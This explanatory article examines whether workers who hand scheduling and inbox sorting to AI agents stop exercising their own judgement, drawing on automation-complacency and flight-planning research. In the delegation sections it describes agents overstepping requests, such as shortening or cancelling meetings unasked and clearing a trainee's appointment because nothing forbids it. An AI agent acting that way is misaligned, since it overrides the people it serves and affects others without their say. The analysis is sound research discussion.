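# Over-reliance on AI assistants that handle logistics at work: do users stop using their own judgement?

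## When does relying on an assistant become relying on it too much?

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools such as a calendar, an inbox or a booking site. Many office workers can now hand an agent their logistics, the work of arranging the times, places, bookings, messages and order of tasks needed to carry out a decision already made. The hope is that they will spend the time they save on judgement, which means deciding what matters, which trade-off to accept, or whether a result is good enough. The worry is that they will stop using their judgement too, because people who no longer arrange their own week stop looking closely at it.

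### Office agents in late 2026

Microsoft's Copilot is built into mail and calendar programs that many firms already use. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, announced on 17 November that Copilot's new Home screen had reached general release. Its Today view gathers mail, calendar entries and Microsoft Teams messages. A Japanese trade press article, ITmedia's *新Copilotは「進んで働く有能な個人秘書」にどこまで近づいたのか*, describes how Today separates items that need action now from those that can wait, drafts emails unprompted and proposes a new time when two events clash. A second product, Autopilot, works with less supervision. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft revamps Copilot with new tools, support for frontier models*, Microsoft says Autopilot can build schedules, handle meetings and contact other people in the organisation. Few people have it yet. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026)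 counted 215 new features in Microsoft's November announcements, 76 of them ready for general use; Autopilot requires early-access membership, an extra licence, or both.

Two simpler functions in Outlook, Microsoft's mail and calendar program, show more exactly what a user hands over. One answers invitations, and Microsoft scheduled its general release for January to March 2026 in a notice to administrators. In a later version, described in another Microsoft notice, users write rules in ordinary language for which meetings Copilot accepts, follows or declines. The other function moves meetings, and Foran (2026) introduced it that February in *Copilot can reschedule conflicting events in Outlook*. The user ticks a box on a personal appointment or a one-to-one meeting and may list acceptable days and times. If the user later accepts or creates another event for the same time, Copilot moves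 the first one to the nearest free slot within those limits without asking again. According to Microsoft's support page, a note of the change appears in Outlook's notifications pane, and the other person receives an ordinary update, as if the user had moved the meeting by hand.

OpenAI's version is the dot, an agent that runs continuously on its own cloud computer. It launched on 29 September 2026, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) promises users "more time and attention for the things you care about". Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026) reported that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and that its owner sets rules for which actions it may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. Actions it may take alone run on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking the user to confirm each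 one. At launch, a company's administrator had to switch dots on for staff with Enterprise accounts. By 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* listed dots as on by default for Enterprise accounts and also available on the Plus, Pro and Business plans. Google has a comparable agent for Gmail and Calendar, described in Digital Matters' *What Is Gemini Agent?* (2026).

Data on how much people use these assistants is limited. The Irish Times' *‘AI should give us more room for the human’* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey of 25,000 employees in which a quarter of UK adults used AI tools every day for their jobs, mostly to search for information, write emails, check facts and make summaries. It also cites Microsoft's 2026 Work Trend Index, which classes 16 per cent of AI users as advanced users of agents who have also redesigned how they work. Neither figure shows how many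 people have handed over a calendar or an inbox, and that group is probably much smaller.

### Reliance, trust and two ways of going wrong

Reliance means acting on a system's output. A manager who sees that Copilot has moved her one-to-one to Wednesday, and turns up on Wednesday, has relied on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish this behaviour from trust, a state of mind in which someone is willing to be vulnerable because they expect the other party to act well. People often rely on systems they trust, but they also rely on systems to save time or lighten their load. The manager may think Copilot chooses poor slots and still accept them because she has forty emails to answer. Her survey answers about trust are therefore weak evidence of how she manages her calendar. Her trust is calibrated when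 she trusts the outputs that are right and distrusts the ones that are wrong, for instance by accepting the agent's times for local meetings but checking its time-zone conversions, where it tends to make mistakes.

A simple definition of over-reliance is accepting an output that is wrong. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's review of about 50 papers, *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, contrasts this with under-reliance, which is rejecting an output that is right. For example, someone who rebuilds a good travel plan by hand has under-relied.

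Scoring people this way has a flaw, which Passi and colleagues illustrate with an example from Fok and Weld. Suppose a person is right 60 per cent of the time at some task and an AI system is right 99.999 per cent of the time. A person who is unsure and follows the system has surely acted sensibly, even on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. Fok and Weld call a verdict based on the result "outcome-graded" and one based on what the person could reasonably expect "strategy-graded". By the second standard, a single missed error proves little about the person who missed it. The more useful definition of over-reliance therefore also includes habitually checking a system less than the stakes and the error rate warrant.

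Passi and colleagues also point out that most studies of reliance assume an output is either right or wrong and that the experimenter knows which. This is a problem for calendar tasks, where an output can be only partly right. For example, an assistant might move a meeting to a free slot on Wednesday when the meeting was meant to settle something before a Tuesday deadline.

Two more terms come from research on people who monitor automation, much of it in aviation. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than is warranted, so that its failures go unnoticed. For example, when Copilot in Outlook cannot find a new slot within the user's limits, it reports this in the notifications pane. A user who has not opened the pane for three weeks will still have two meetings at ten o'clock when the day comes. Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or failing to act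 because the system gave no warning. A manager shows this bias if Today lists a client's complaint among the things that can wait and she leaves it until Thursday, even though she has read it and feels uneasy. She also shows it if she misses a deadline she knew about because nothing flagged it. Unlike complacency, automation bias can occur even when the user is looking directly at the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues note that over-reliance is usually unintentional, so asking people whether they over-rely on an assistant is unlikely to reveal much.

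### Three things that "not using your judgement" can mean

The plainest meaning is that people do not check the result. The agent books a hotel, and nobody looks at the dates.

Over-reliance can also mean that people stop forming preferences of their own. Pamela Maynard, a Microsoft executive interviewed by The Irish Times, describes an agent that holds her priorities and calendar and uses them for "shaping my week, surfacing what needs my attention". She could verify every entry in such a week and find no mistake, but that wouldn't show whether she still works out for herself what matters or takes it from the agent's list. Small software rules can also determine what counts as important. Outlook's rescheduling stops after moving a meeting five times because, Microsoft explains, the meeting is "probably not a priority". That is often a fair guess, but busy people also keep moving meetings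 that may matter, such as a weekly talk with a struggling junior colleague.

Users who try to delegate only logistics may hand over some judgement too, because the boundary between the two is not always clear. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *اختبرتُ 12 وكيلاً من وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي... وإليكم النتائج*, the writer tested twelve agents on jobs such as booking train tickets and reporting on overnight email, and resolved to delegate side tasks while keeping the thinking and the writing. The side tasks included scanning the inbox for important messages. Deciding which messages are important takes judgement, though a user who gives the agent a clear rule, such as flagging anything from the auditors, has already made that judgement. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* draws a similar distinction for shopping, between finding a bargain and deciding whether to buy it.

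The last meaning is that people lose the ability to plan. The loss shows only when the agent is unavailable or the person has to overrule it. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use an outside aid to remember or think for them. A paper diary is one such aid, and few people mind that they remember less because of it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of letting a system replace one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other, and both can lead to deskilling. They accept that a narrow loss, such as slower mental arithmetic, may be tolerable when the tool is reliable, the skill is self-contained and errors do little harm. They worry more about broad capacities such as critical reasoning, where language models are not yet dependable enough to fall back on.

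Planning a week seems to fall on both sides of that divide. Finding an hour when four people are free is like arithmetic, but deciding what to prioritize when two deadlines collide is closer to the capacities that Ibrahim and colleagues want to protect. People may learn to make those decisions partly by struggling to fit the four calendars together.

Someone can show judgement in one of these senses and not in another, which is a reason to be wary of any study that measures only one and reports on "judgement". For example, a person can set careful limits on when meetings may move and plan well when the system is down, yet never look at the outcome. The different senses also need different remedies. An approval button may prompt someone to check a booking, but it appears after the agent has made its proposal, so it does little to help the person form a preference first. A cognitive forcing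 function, an interface step that makes the user think before seeing or accepting a system's answer, could do that, for example by asking for the day's two main priorities before Today opens.

### When a check is worth making

Checking less is not in itself a fault. Nobody has good reason to verify every cancelled meeting that an agent clears from a calendar, and a user who did so would have kept most of the work that the agent was supposed to take over. The sensible amount of checking depends on four quantities:

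- p, the chance that the agent has made an error
- d, the chance that a check finds the error
- L, the cost of the error if it goes through
- c, the cost of the check

Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the user pays c and still bears the errors that the check misses, which cost p × (1 − d) × L on average. The check leaves the user better off when

p × d × L > c

This assumes that a user who finds an error can fix it without further loss. If the fix takes time, L should include only the loss that catching the error avoids.

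Suppose an agent gets one meeting in fifty wrong, and each mistake wastes an hour. A check takes one minute and catches four errors in five, so on average it saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.96 minutes. That is slightly less than the minute it takes, so the check is not worth making. Now suppose the agent books flights with the same error rate and the same one-minute check, but each mistake wastes 600 minutes in queues, rebooking and a lost day. The check then saves 9.6 minutes on average. The user can stop checking once the agent errs less than about once in 48 meetings or once in 480 flights. At a 2% error rate, someone who never checks is therefore relying on the agent reasonably for meetings but too much for flights.

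Generative AI can make checking harder. Passi and colleagues observe that reading through a generated email draft or travel itinerary takes more mental effort than glancing at an autocomplete suggestion, and that people who find verification laborious often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. A tidy itinerary can therefore raise c and lower d. The losses may also fall on someone else. If Copilot moves a meeting to a bad time, the colleague who crosses town for it bears part of L, and a user who considers only her own time will check too little.

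The hardest quantity to know is p, because a user has to estimate it from the errors that people discover. Many logistics errors are silent, meaning that they produce no warning and people find them only by looking. The meeting that moved past its deadline is an example. Copilot reports a successful reschedule because the move succeeded by its own rules, and the colleague has no special reason to question what looks like the manager's own decision.

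If the agent in the one-hour meeting example has a true error rate of 5 per cent but the user notices only 40 per cent of the errors, the rate looks like 2 per cent. From that rate, the user correctly calculates that a check would save 0.96 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes, and skips it. At the true rate, the check would save 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. Skipping it therefore wastes a net 1.4 minutes per meeting, or 280 minutes across 200 meetings.

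Some errors that nobody notices waste little time, and L is smaller for those. Often, though, an unnoticed error does harm the user, and she blames something else. For example, a colleague makes a decision without her because of the error, and she concludes that he is high-handed.

A user who stops checking also loses the evidence that would persuade her to start again. If she checked every meeting, she would catch 80 per cent of the errors, see a rate of at least 4 per cent, and calculate that the check saves about 1.9 minutes, so she would keep checking. Once she stops for a busy fortnight, the rate she sees drops to 2 per cent and the agent seems to have improved. Spot checks are of limited help, because a single calendar contains too few errors to estimate the rate reliably. At the true rate of 5 per cent, users who carefully checked fifty meetings each would find two errors on average,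 and about one in eight would find none. An employer or vendor that pooled spot checks from thousands of calendars could estimate the rate far more accurately than any individual user.

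## What did earlier research find about people who monitor automation?

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and an operator stayed on to monitor them. Engineers installed the computer because it controlled the plant better than the operator did, but then asked the operator to check that it was doing so properly. They also expected the operator to take over in an emergency, when the work is hardest, using skills that had gone unpractised since the computer arrived. Bainbridge doubted that anyone could even monitor the computer effectively, because older research on vigilance suggested that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

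### Watching gauges while doing something else

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. They ran two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulation, in four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, each participant had to keep a drifting marker on target by hand, manage the fuel and watch for system malfunctions, all at the same time. An automatic routine did most of the watching and dealt with the malfunctions it caught, but the participant had to notice the ones it missed.

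The experimenters varied how reliably the routine caught malfunctions. For some participants it caught a constant share, either high or low, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. Participants noticed 33 per cent of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82 per cent when it fluctuated, a gap that appeared after about 20 minutes. The constant group included people whose routine was always poor, so the consistency of the routine's performance seems to have reduced their attention more than its quality did.

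Participants who only had to monitor the system caught nearly every failure, whether or not the routine was steady, so they could evidently read the display and recognise a failure. They missed failures when they also had to steer a marker and manage fuel.

An office agent that handles meetings the same way every week resembles the steady routine. The other group probably stayed alert because they kept running into periods when the automation performed badly. A calendar agent's user may have nothing similar to keep them alert, because many of the agent's errors produce no visible sign.

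The automation in these experiments failed far more often than anyone would tolerate from a product. Molloy and Parasuraman tested conditions closer to ordinary use in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once. About half of the participants who were doing several tasks at once missed the failure. A single error is therefore no easier to catch than repeated ones, and a good scheduling agent would make errors only rarely.

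### An experiment that found almost no effect

An earlier study, Thackray and Touchstone's *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), looked for complacency and mostly did not find it. The researchers had 40 students monitor a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labelled with its altitude and speed, moved along two flight paths. The students had to spot potential collisions, meaning any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students had help from a computer that announced these, but were warned that it would miss a few and that they were the backup. The computer missed two potential collisions, one in the first quarter of the session and one in the last 10 to 15 minutes. Each stayed on the screen for 90 seconds.

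Thackray and Touchstone expected the students with the computer's help to miss more of the potential collisions it failed to flag, and to get worse as the session went on. The 20 aided students, who faced two such events each, caught 35 of the 40 potential collisions, while the unaided students caught 36. Reliance on the computer was evident only in response times. The aided students took an average of 28 seconds to catch the first potential collision, compared with 14 seconds for the unaided students. By the end, the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, mainly because the unaided students had slowed down.

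The 1993 experiments suggest that the effect was so small because these students had only the screen to watch. They were also looking for another kind of fault, in which three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, so even the aided students had a reason to keep reading the labels where a collision course would show. The first miss may also have made them more careful, which would explain why they were no slower than the others at the second. The sample was small too, with two events per student, so the study could easily have failed to detect a real difference of ten percentage points between the groups.

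### Attention moves to the other work

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews two decades of such experiments and explains complacency mainly as a matter of attention. Manual work needs some attention constantly, because the marker drifts as soon as the operator looks away. The automated task needs none while it is going well, so the operator's attention moves to the manual work. Complacency in this sense occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. People don't have to be lazy to become complacent in this way, and they don't necessarily have to trust the machine very much.

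The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey traced both problems partly to attention and treated them as overlapping. A firm that tells its staff to "always review what the agent does" should therefore not expect much from the reminder alone, and copying in a second colleague may not be enough either.

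People delegate logistics to make time for other work, but in the laboratory, having other work to do made people miss the automation's failures. A manager hands over her calendar so that she can write a budget or talk to a client. If she gave the agent her full attention, she would probably catch most of its visible mistakes, as the participants with a single task did, but then she would gain nothing by delegating. Vendors promise more attention for other things, but if the same effect holds here, some of that is attention she would have used to notice errors.

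The figure of 33 per cent can't be used to estimate how often office workers miss errors. The simulations needed constant attention, and people who didn't notice a failure in time could no longer catch it. A hotel booking for the wrong night stays in the confirmation email, so the traveller can have weeks to find the mistake. That should make divided attention less harmful in logistics than in a cockpit.

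Other differences make an office worker more likely to miss failures. The participants were told to look for failures, knew roughly what one would look like, and had an experimenter recording their results. A manager isn't told to check her calendar for mistakes, and to notice that a meeting has moved past its deadline, she also has to remember what the meeting was for. The general finding that people miss more when they have competing work is more likely to hold in offices than any of the percentages.

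### The dispute over the word

Some researchers think that "complacency" explains very little. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. They argued that the term replaces one broad label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure. They also argued that it cannot be proved wrong, because a missed failure is both what complacency is meant to explain and the evidence for it. Their third objection was that people apply the term to situations it was never meant to cover, which is a reason for caution in extending it from aviation to AI assistants at work. They wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on what people do.

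Hollnagel and Dekker returned to the theme twenty years later in *The ironies of human factors* (2024), whose title echoes Bainbridge's. They traced many of the field's troubles to its habit of treating people as components of a work system. Someone who thinks that way will tend to treat a person who misses a failure as a faulty part, when the fault may lie with whoever designed a job of watching for something that almost never happens.

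Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered the 2004 paper in 2008, defending a wider group of concepts that included trust in automation and mental workload. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiological signals and questionnaires, and can use them to make predictions that could prove wrong. The monitoring experiments partly support this argument. For example, the prediction that people will miss more failures when they have other tasks could have proved wrong, and researchers can test it by observing behaviour alone. The criticism that the theory is weak is more convincing, and researchers who accept the effect have made it too. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates the effect on a computer, describes the circumstances that produce complacency as well understood in practice but lacking a strong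 psychological theory.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a different objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). They pointed out that an operator watching several displays should look only rarely at one that seldom shows anything wrong, so even an operator who does the job well will miss some failures between glances. Suppose a fault shows for ten seconds and the operator should ideally glance at that display every thirty seconds. An operator who does this will catch one fault in three, which is about what the people with steady automation managed in 1993. In their view, a missed failure proves complacency only if the researcher can also show that the person looked less often than they should have.

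The objection is a good one, and later researchers have tried to meet it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out a way to calculate the best pattern of glances for a flight simulation with one automated task, then compares it with data from earlier experiments. In the model, the best pattern is the same however reliable the automation is. If that is right, the large difference in failures caught by people with steady automation and people with fluctuating automation means that either the first group looked too seldom or the second looked too often. The comparison gave some support to both sides. People with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were growing complacent.

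In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey measured checking more directly. Their participants ran a simulated life-support system with a computer that diagnosed the system's faults. The experimenters knew which readings a person would have to look at to confirm each diagnosis, so they could count the readings that people skipped, whether or not the diagnosis was wrong. Participants did skip some readings, but this measure doesn't show whether a full check would have been worth the time.

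Counting missed errors alone doesn't show whether people who use AI assistants at work are checking at a sensible rate or have stopped checking. Researchers also need to record what users looked at and roughly estimate how much the errors would have harmed them.

### When the software proposes the plan

Flight-planning studies from the 1990s are closer than studies of gauge monitoring to the task of reviewing a week that an AI agent has arranged. In them, software proposed a plan and a person had to decide whether it was good enough. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Their screens showed the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead, and the software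 calculated fuel use and arrival time for any route.

Ten pilots used each of three versions:

- **Sketching:** the pilot drew routes one point at a time, and the computer filled in details such as fuel and altitude.
- **On request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** the computer also offered a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one, and chose it to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

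Pilots with the on-request and automatic versions could still sketch their own routes. All the pilots handled the same four flights in the same order. Each figure in the table is out of ten pilots, and the figures are listed in the order sketching / on request / automatic.

| Flight | Worked out routes in more than one direction | Ended with the software's route or direction |
|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | 4 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 9 / 9 |
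| Oakland to Joliet | 8 / 5 / 4 | 6 / 9 / 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 / 3 / 9 | 1 / 3 / 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 / 5 / 9 | 5 / 5 / 7 |

On the flight from Portland, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Nearly all of those who were given a route by the computer took it, and it passed fairly close to the bad weather. Six of the ten who sketched their own routes stayed farther away. Layton and colleagues explained the difference using what the pilots said aloud as they planned. To draw the next leg, pilots had to zoom in on a point where the shorter route ran close to the forecast storm, and they began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who were given a finished route saw a line on a national map and thought it looked fine. The researchers said they had not foreseen this difference. It did no harm here, since all of these routes were reasonable.

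The software helped pilots on the Oakland flight. Four pilots in the sketching group went south, where the storm looked smaller, and flew into headwinds. They used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in the sketching group had never opened the wind map.

The researchers chose the San Antonio flight because the software handled it badly. The software treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested a route east between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge. One pilot in ten chose this route after sketching routes themselves, three in ten when they could ask the software for a route, and four in ten when the software suggested it unprompted.

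Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them noted the eastern route, built a western one, and ruled it out only because they saw moderate turbulence on its last third. They then went back to the eastern route without asking how it would look if the forecast was wrong. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. This was why Layton and colleagues called terms like "overreliant" "rather shallow labels". Dekker and Hollnagel made a similar complaint about the term "complacency" ten years later.

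Some pilots who planned by hand also chose poor routes. One who sketched a route unaided arrived at the same poor eastern route by choosing each point in turn and never comparing whole routes. Another went east around the entire storm and used 24 per cent more fuel than a reasonable western route required. Layton and colleagues therefore rejected the simple rule that designers should avoid automation to keep people involved. They suggested that the computer could show its best route in each direction, so that the pilot would have to look at the data to choose. However, they warned that people might then fixate on those routes and miss a better one.

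The New Orleans flight had no clearly right answer. The northern route was slightly faster and used slightly less fuel, while the southern route stayed further from a storm that might move. A third of the pilots preferred the extra safety. The automation suggested the northern route, and seven of the ten pilots who saw the suggestion chose it, compared with five in each of the other groups. That difference is too small to mean much, but it points to an effect that would be hard to detect in an office, because a default that nudges people on a question of preference doesn't produce an identifiable error.

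The famous comparison, four pilots in ten against one in ten, is also based on few people. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. There is stronger evidence that the software changed how pilots explored their options. On the Portland flight, four of the ten pilots in the sketching group worked out routes on both sides of the storm, while none of the other 20 did. That gap would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

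*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the team then repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who help to plan flights. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) considered the two groups together in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They concluded that a recommendation that arrives early in a person's own thinking about a problem can significantly affect how they assess the situation and compare the alternatives. Having a human make the final decision, the usual safeguard for fallible software, is then weaker than it looks, because the software has already influenced that person's view of the problem.

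Booking a trip by hand is somewhat like sketching a route. A traveller who picks each flight herself will notice that the connection in Frankfurt is only 40 minutes, and may think about what happens if the first plane is late. If an agent sends her a finished itinerary, she may check only the price and the arrival time before approving it. The comparison is limited because the pilots were experts working on a difficult problem with a storm ahead, whereas most office plans are easier and most bad ones do less harm. The pilots also knew that no real passengers were on board.

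In the gauge experiments, people missed failures because they were busy with other tasks, and looking more often would have helped. The pilots on the San Antonio flight had no other work competing for their attention and were looking directly at the problem, but four of the ten who had an automatic suggestion still ended up with the bad route. A manager who spends ten quiet minutes reviewing her agent's plan for the week will probably catch more wrong dates and double bookings, but she may still judge the plan only against the alternatives it brings to mind.

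## Where does logistics end and judgement begin?

When a manager approves an agent's plan for her week, she accepts some clerical work and some decisions in one go. One way to separate them is to divide the work into steps. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, described four that a machine can take over:

1. gathering information, for example by reading five people's calendars
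2. analysing it, for example by working out which hours all five have free
3. selecting an action, such as holding the meeting on Thursday at three
4. carrying it out, in this case by sending the invitations

A machine can do more or less of the work at each step. When selecting an action, it might only list options, or pick one and act unless the person objects, or pick one and act without asking. Some steps can be more automated than others. In a hospital, a computer could make the diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment entirely to the doctor, or the reverse.

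### What happens when the automation fails

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared two or more degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it acted more independently at a given step or took over later steps. They summarised each experiment with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when performance improves as automation increases.

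People did better with more automation as long as it worked (average correlation 0.51 across 16 experiments). When it broke down and they had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation tended to do worse (−0.34 across nine experiments). The average correlation was −0.90 in the experiments that compared a system that analysed information with one that also selected an action. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose their own actions stay familiar enough with the situation to take over. If the same is true in offices, an agent that lists the free hours leaves its user better prepared for a breakdown than one that books the meeting.

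The −0.90 correlation is less reliable than it looks. Six experiments made that comparison, but the published results indicate that only two of them tested people after a breakdown. The researchers also found the pattern after the fact, while looking through several features that might explain why the experiments disagreed. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with ranks and treated every statistically insignificant difference as a tie. The correlation therefore measures how consistently people did worse, but not by how much. The participants in most of the experiments were students.

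A breakdown is also more like a morning when Copilot is down than like most calendar errors, where Copilot has picked a bad hour and nobody has noticed. Onnasch and colleagues counted mistakes such as following wrong advice separately, under situation awareness, which is how well people understood what was going on. Awareness got worse with more automation in five experiments, stayed the same in four and improved in two. So the meta-analysis is better evidence that people struggle to take over from an agent than that they overlook its mistakes.

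The four steps don't match the division between logistics and judgement. Selecting an hour takes no judgement if only one is free, while sorting an inbox can take a lot, even though it belongs mostly to the first two steps.

### Delegating an action or delegating a goal

The Italian researchers Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone offered a more useful distinction. In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), they argued that any account of an agent's autonomy should start from the kinds and levels of delegation. A year later, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, they set out two extremes. In closed delegation, the person specifies the task completely and the agent only executes it, for example, "Invite these five people to Room 4 on Thursday at three." In open delegation, the person specifies a result, or an action in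 outline, and the agent works out the rest, for example, "Get the five of us together this week." They say an agent has discretion when the person has delegated some decision about the task along with the task itself.

Conditions can also be open or closed. The condition in "If the finance director declines, move the meeting to Friday at ten" is closed because it specifies exactly when the agent should act. An open condition, as in "Move it if necessary", leaves the agent to decide what counts as necessary.

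Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a person delegating a task often lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge to specify it fully, so laziness is not the only reason people leave details open. The manager can't name the hour because she doesn't know what is in the other four calendars, which is why she wants help.

An agent that tries to be helpful can take on even more discretion. If asked to book an hour-long meeting, it might also draft an agenda. Falcone and Castelfranchi would call this overhelp, because it goes beyond the request without changing the plan. The agent might instead book half an hour because the last three meetings finished early. They would call this critical help, because it achieves the result by changing what the person asked for. It might even cancel the meeting because an email thread seems to have settled the matter. The manager could welcome any of these. But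 Falcone and Castelfranchi note that the more an agent can solve problems and choose between alternatives, the more likely it is to do something other than what the person expected.

They treat checking as a separate task, which the person can keep, give to the agent, give to someone else or drop. The choice can be implicit in how the person delegates the main task, so a user who turns on automatic rescheduling may give up checking without deciding to.

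### Finding an hour for five people

Suppose the manager tells her agent to "find an hour this week for the five of us". Reading and comparing the calendars is logistics. Booking the hour is also logistics if only one is free.

How often that happens depends on how busy the five people are. If each is busy for half of a 40-hour week, and their busy hours fall at random, the chance that all five are free in a given hour is 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32. The chance that the week contains no such hour is (1 − 1/32)⁴⁰, or about 28 per cent. If each is busy for 60 per cent of the week, the chance of having no shared free hour rises to about 66 per cent. Real calendars aren't random, and colleagues who keep the same afternoons clear will find an hour more easily, but a busier team will still more often have no hour when everyone is free.

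In a week when no hour is free for everyone, the agent has to move an appointment, leave someone out, shorten the meeting or put it off. Thursday at three might work if the analyst moved her talk with a trainee, or if the finance director moved a call with the bank. An agent that goes by seniority would move the talk with the trainee, while one that goes by how often each appointment has already moved might move the bank call. Either could be right, and the manager's instruction doesn't settle which. She gave the same instruction in weeks that had a shared free hour, and she may not have known that this week had none. Experimenters have also given people with planning agents the task of planning a trip, which can require the same kind of choice once the only direct flight is full.

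The manager also had to decide whether the meeting was worth holding. Someone who arranges it by hand may reconsider after the third clash and send an email instead. With an agent, finding a time takes her almost no effort, so she has less reason to ask whether five people should give up an hour. This saves her trouble when the meeting is needed, but also makes it easier to call one that isn't.

### Sorting an inbox

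Users can see a badly timed meeting in their calendar, but mistakes in sorting an inbox by importance are harder to spot because users mostly see the messages the agent ranked high. Suppose 12 of the day's 100 emails deserve an answer today, and the agent's top 15 include 10 of them. A user who reads only those 15 will notice the five that didn't belong there but not the two that are missing.

As a result, her corrections will be one-sided. She can tell the agent to stop promoting newsletters, but she can't complain about a supplier's query she never read. As the newsletters disappear, the list will look better to her whether or not the agent has improved at finding important messages.

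Omissions are easier to find when the agent follows a rule the user set, such as putting everything from the auditors at the top, because the user can search for the auditors' address to see whether the agent missed anything.

### Four tests

The two examples suggest four questions to ask about a task before handing it over.

- Does the instruction settle the right answer?
- Can the user undo the result?
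- Whose interests does the task trade off?
- Can the user see what the agent left out?

One way to tell whether an instruction delegates judgement is to ask whether two competent assistants, given the same calendars and the same request, could reasonably come back with different answers. If not, the user has delegated only logistics. The most common reason their answers would differ is that the request involves trading off people's interests, which a user who thinks only of her own week can easily miss.

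The other two questions are about what happens if the agent makes a mistake. Buying a non-refundable train ticket for a stated date and time involves no judgement, but the booking is worth checking before the agent pays. An agent that shows the manager which hours it rejected may still have made a judgement, but the manager can then disagree.

| Task | Does the instruction settle the answer? | Can the user undo the result? | Whose interests does it trade off? | Can the user see what the agent left out? |
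|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the only hour all five have free | Yes | Usually | Hardly anyone's | Yes, by looking at the calendars |
| Move an appointment to make room | No | Partly, since people may have made new plans | The five, and whoever had the appointment | Only if the agent lists the alternatives |
| Put emails from the auditors first | Yes | Yes | Hardly anyone's | Yes, with a search |
| Put important emails first | No | Partly, since a late reply stays late | The user's, and those of everyone waiting for an answer | Rarely, unless she reads the rest |

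Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, give a longer list for AI agents in general. Their paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, names eleven features of a task that should affect how someone delegates it. One is reversibility. In their example, drafting an email is reversible, but sending it to someone outside the organisation is not. Another is subjectivity, or how far success depends on preference. They expect highly subjective tasks to need a person who specifies the values and gives repeated feedback. They also include verifiability, or how much work it takes to confirm that a result is right. They have no separate entry for whose interests a task trades off, which is a serious omission for a shared calendar.

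Their paper is more helpful on what an agent should do when its instructions don't cover a situation. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisational studies, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. The zone is wide for current AI systems, because a model generally complies unless a request clearly violates its safety rules or instructions. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about requests that pass through several agents. The manager's agent might ask the analyst's agent to clear Thursday at three, and the analyst's agent might comply because nothing forbids it. The trainee then loses her meeting, although no person decided that it mattered less.

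They propose that agents recognise when a permitted request is too ambiguous in context, and then question it or ask a person to verify it. In the meeting example, the agent would report that no hour is free. This is a design proposal, and the argument for it rests on an analogy with human organisations. It also has a drawback, since a manager who has to answer a question about every meeting might as well arrange the meetings herself.

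### What people say they want to hand over

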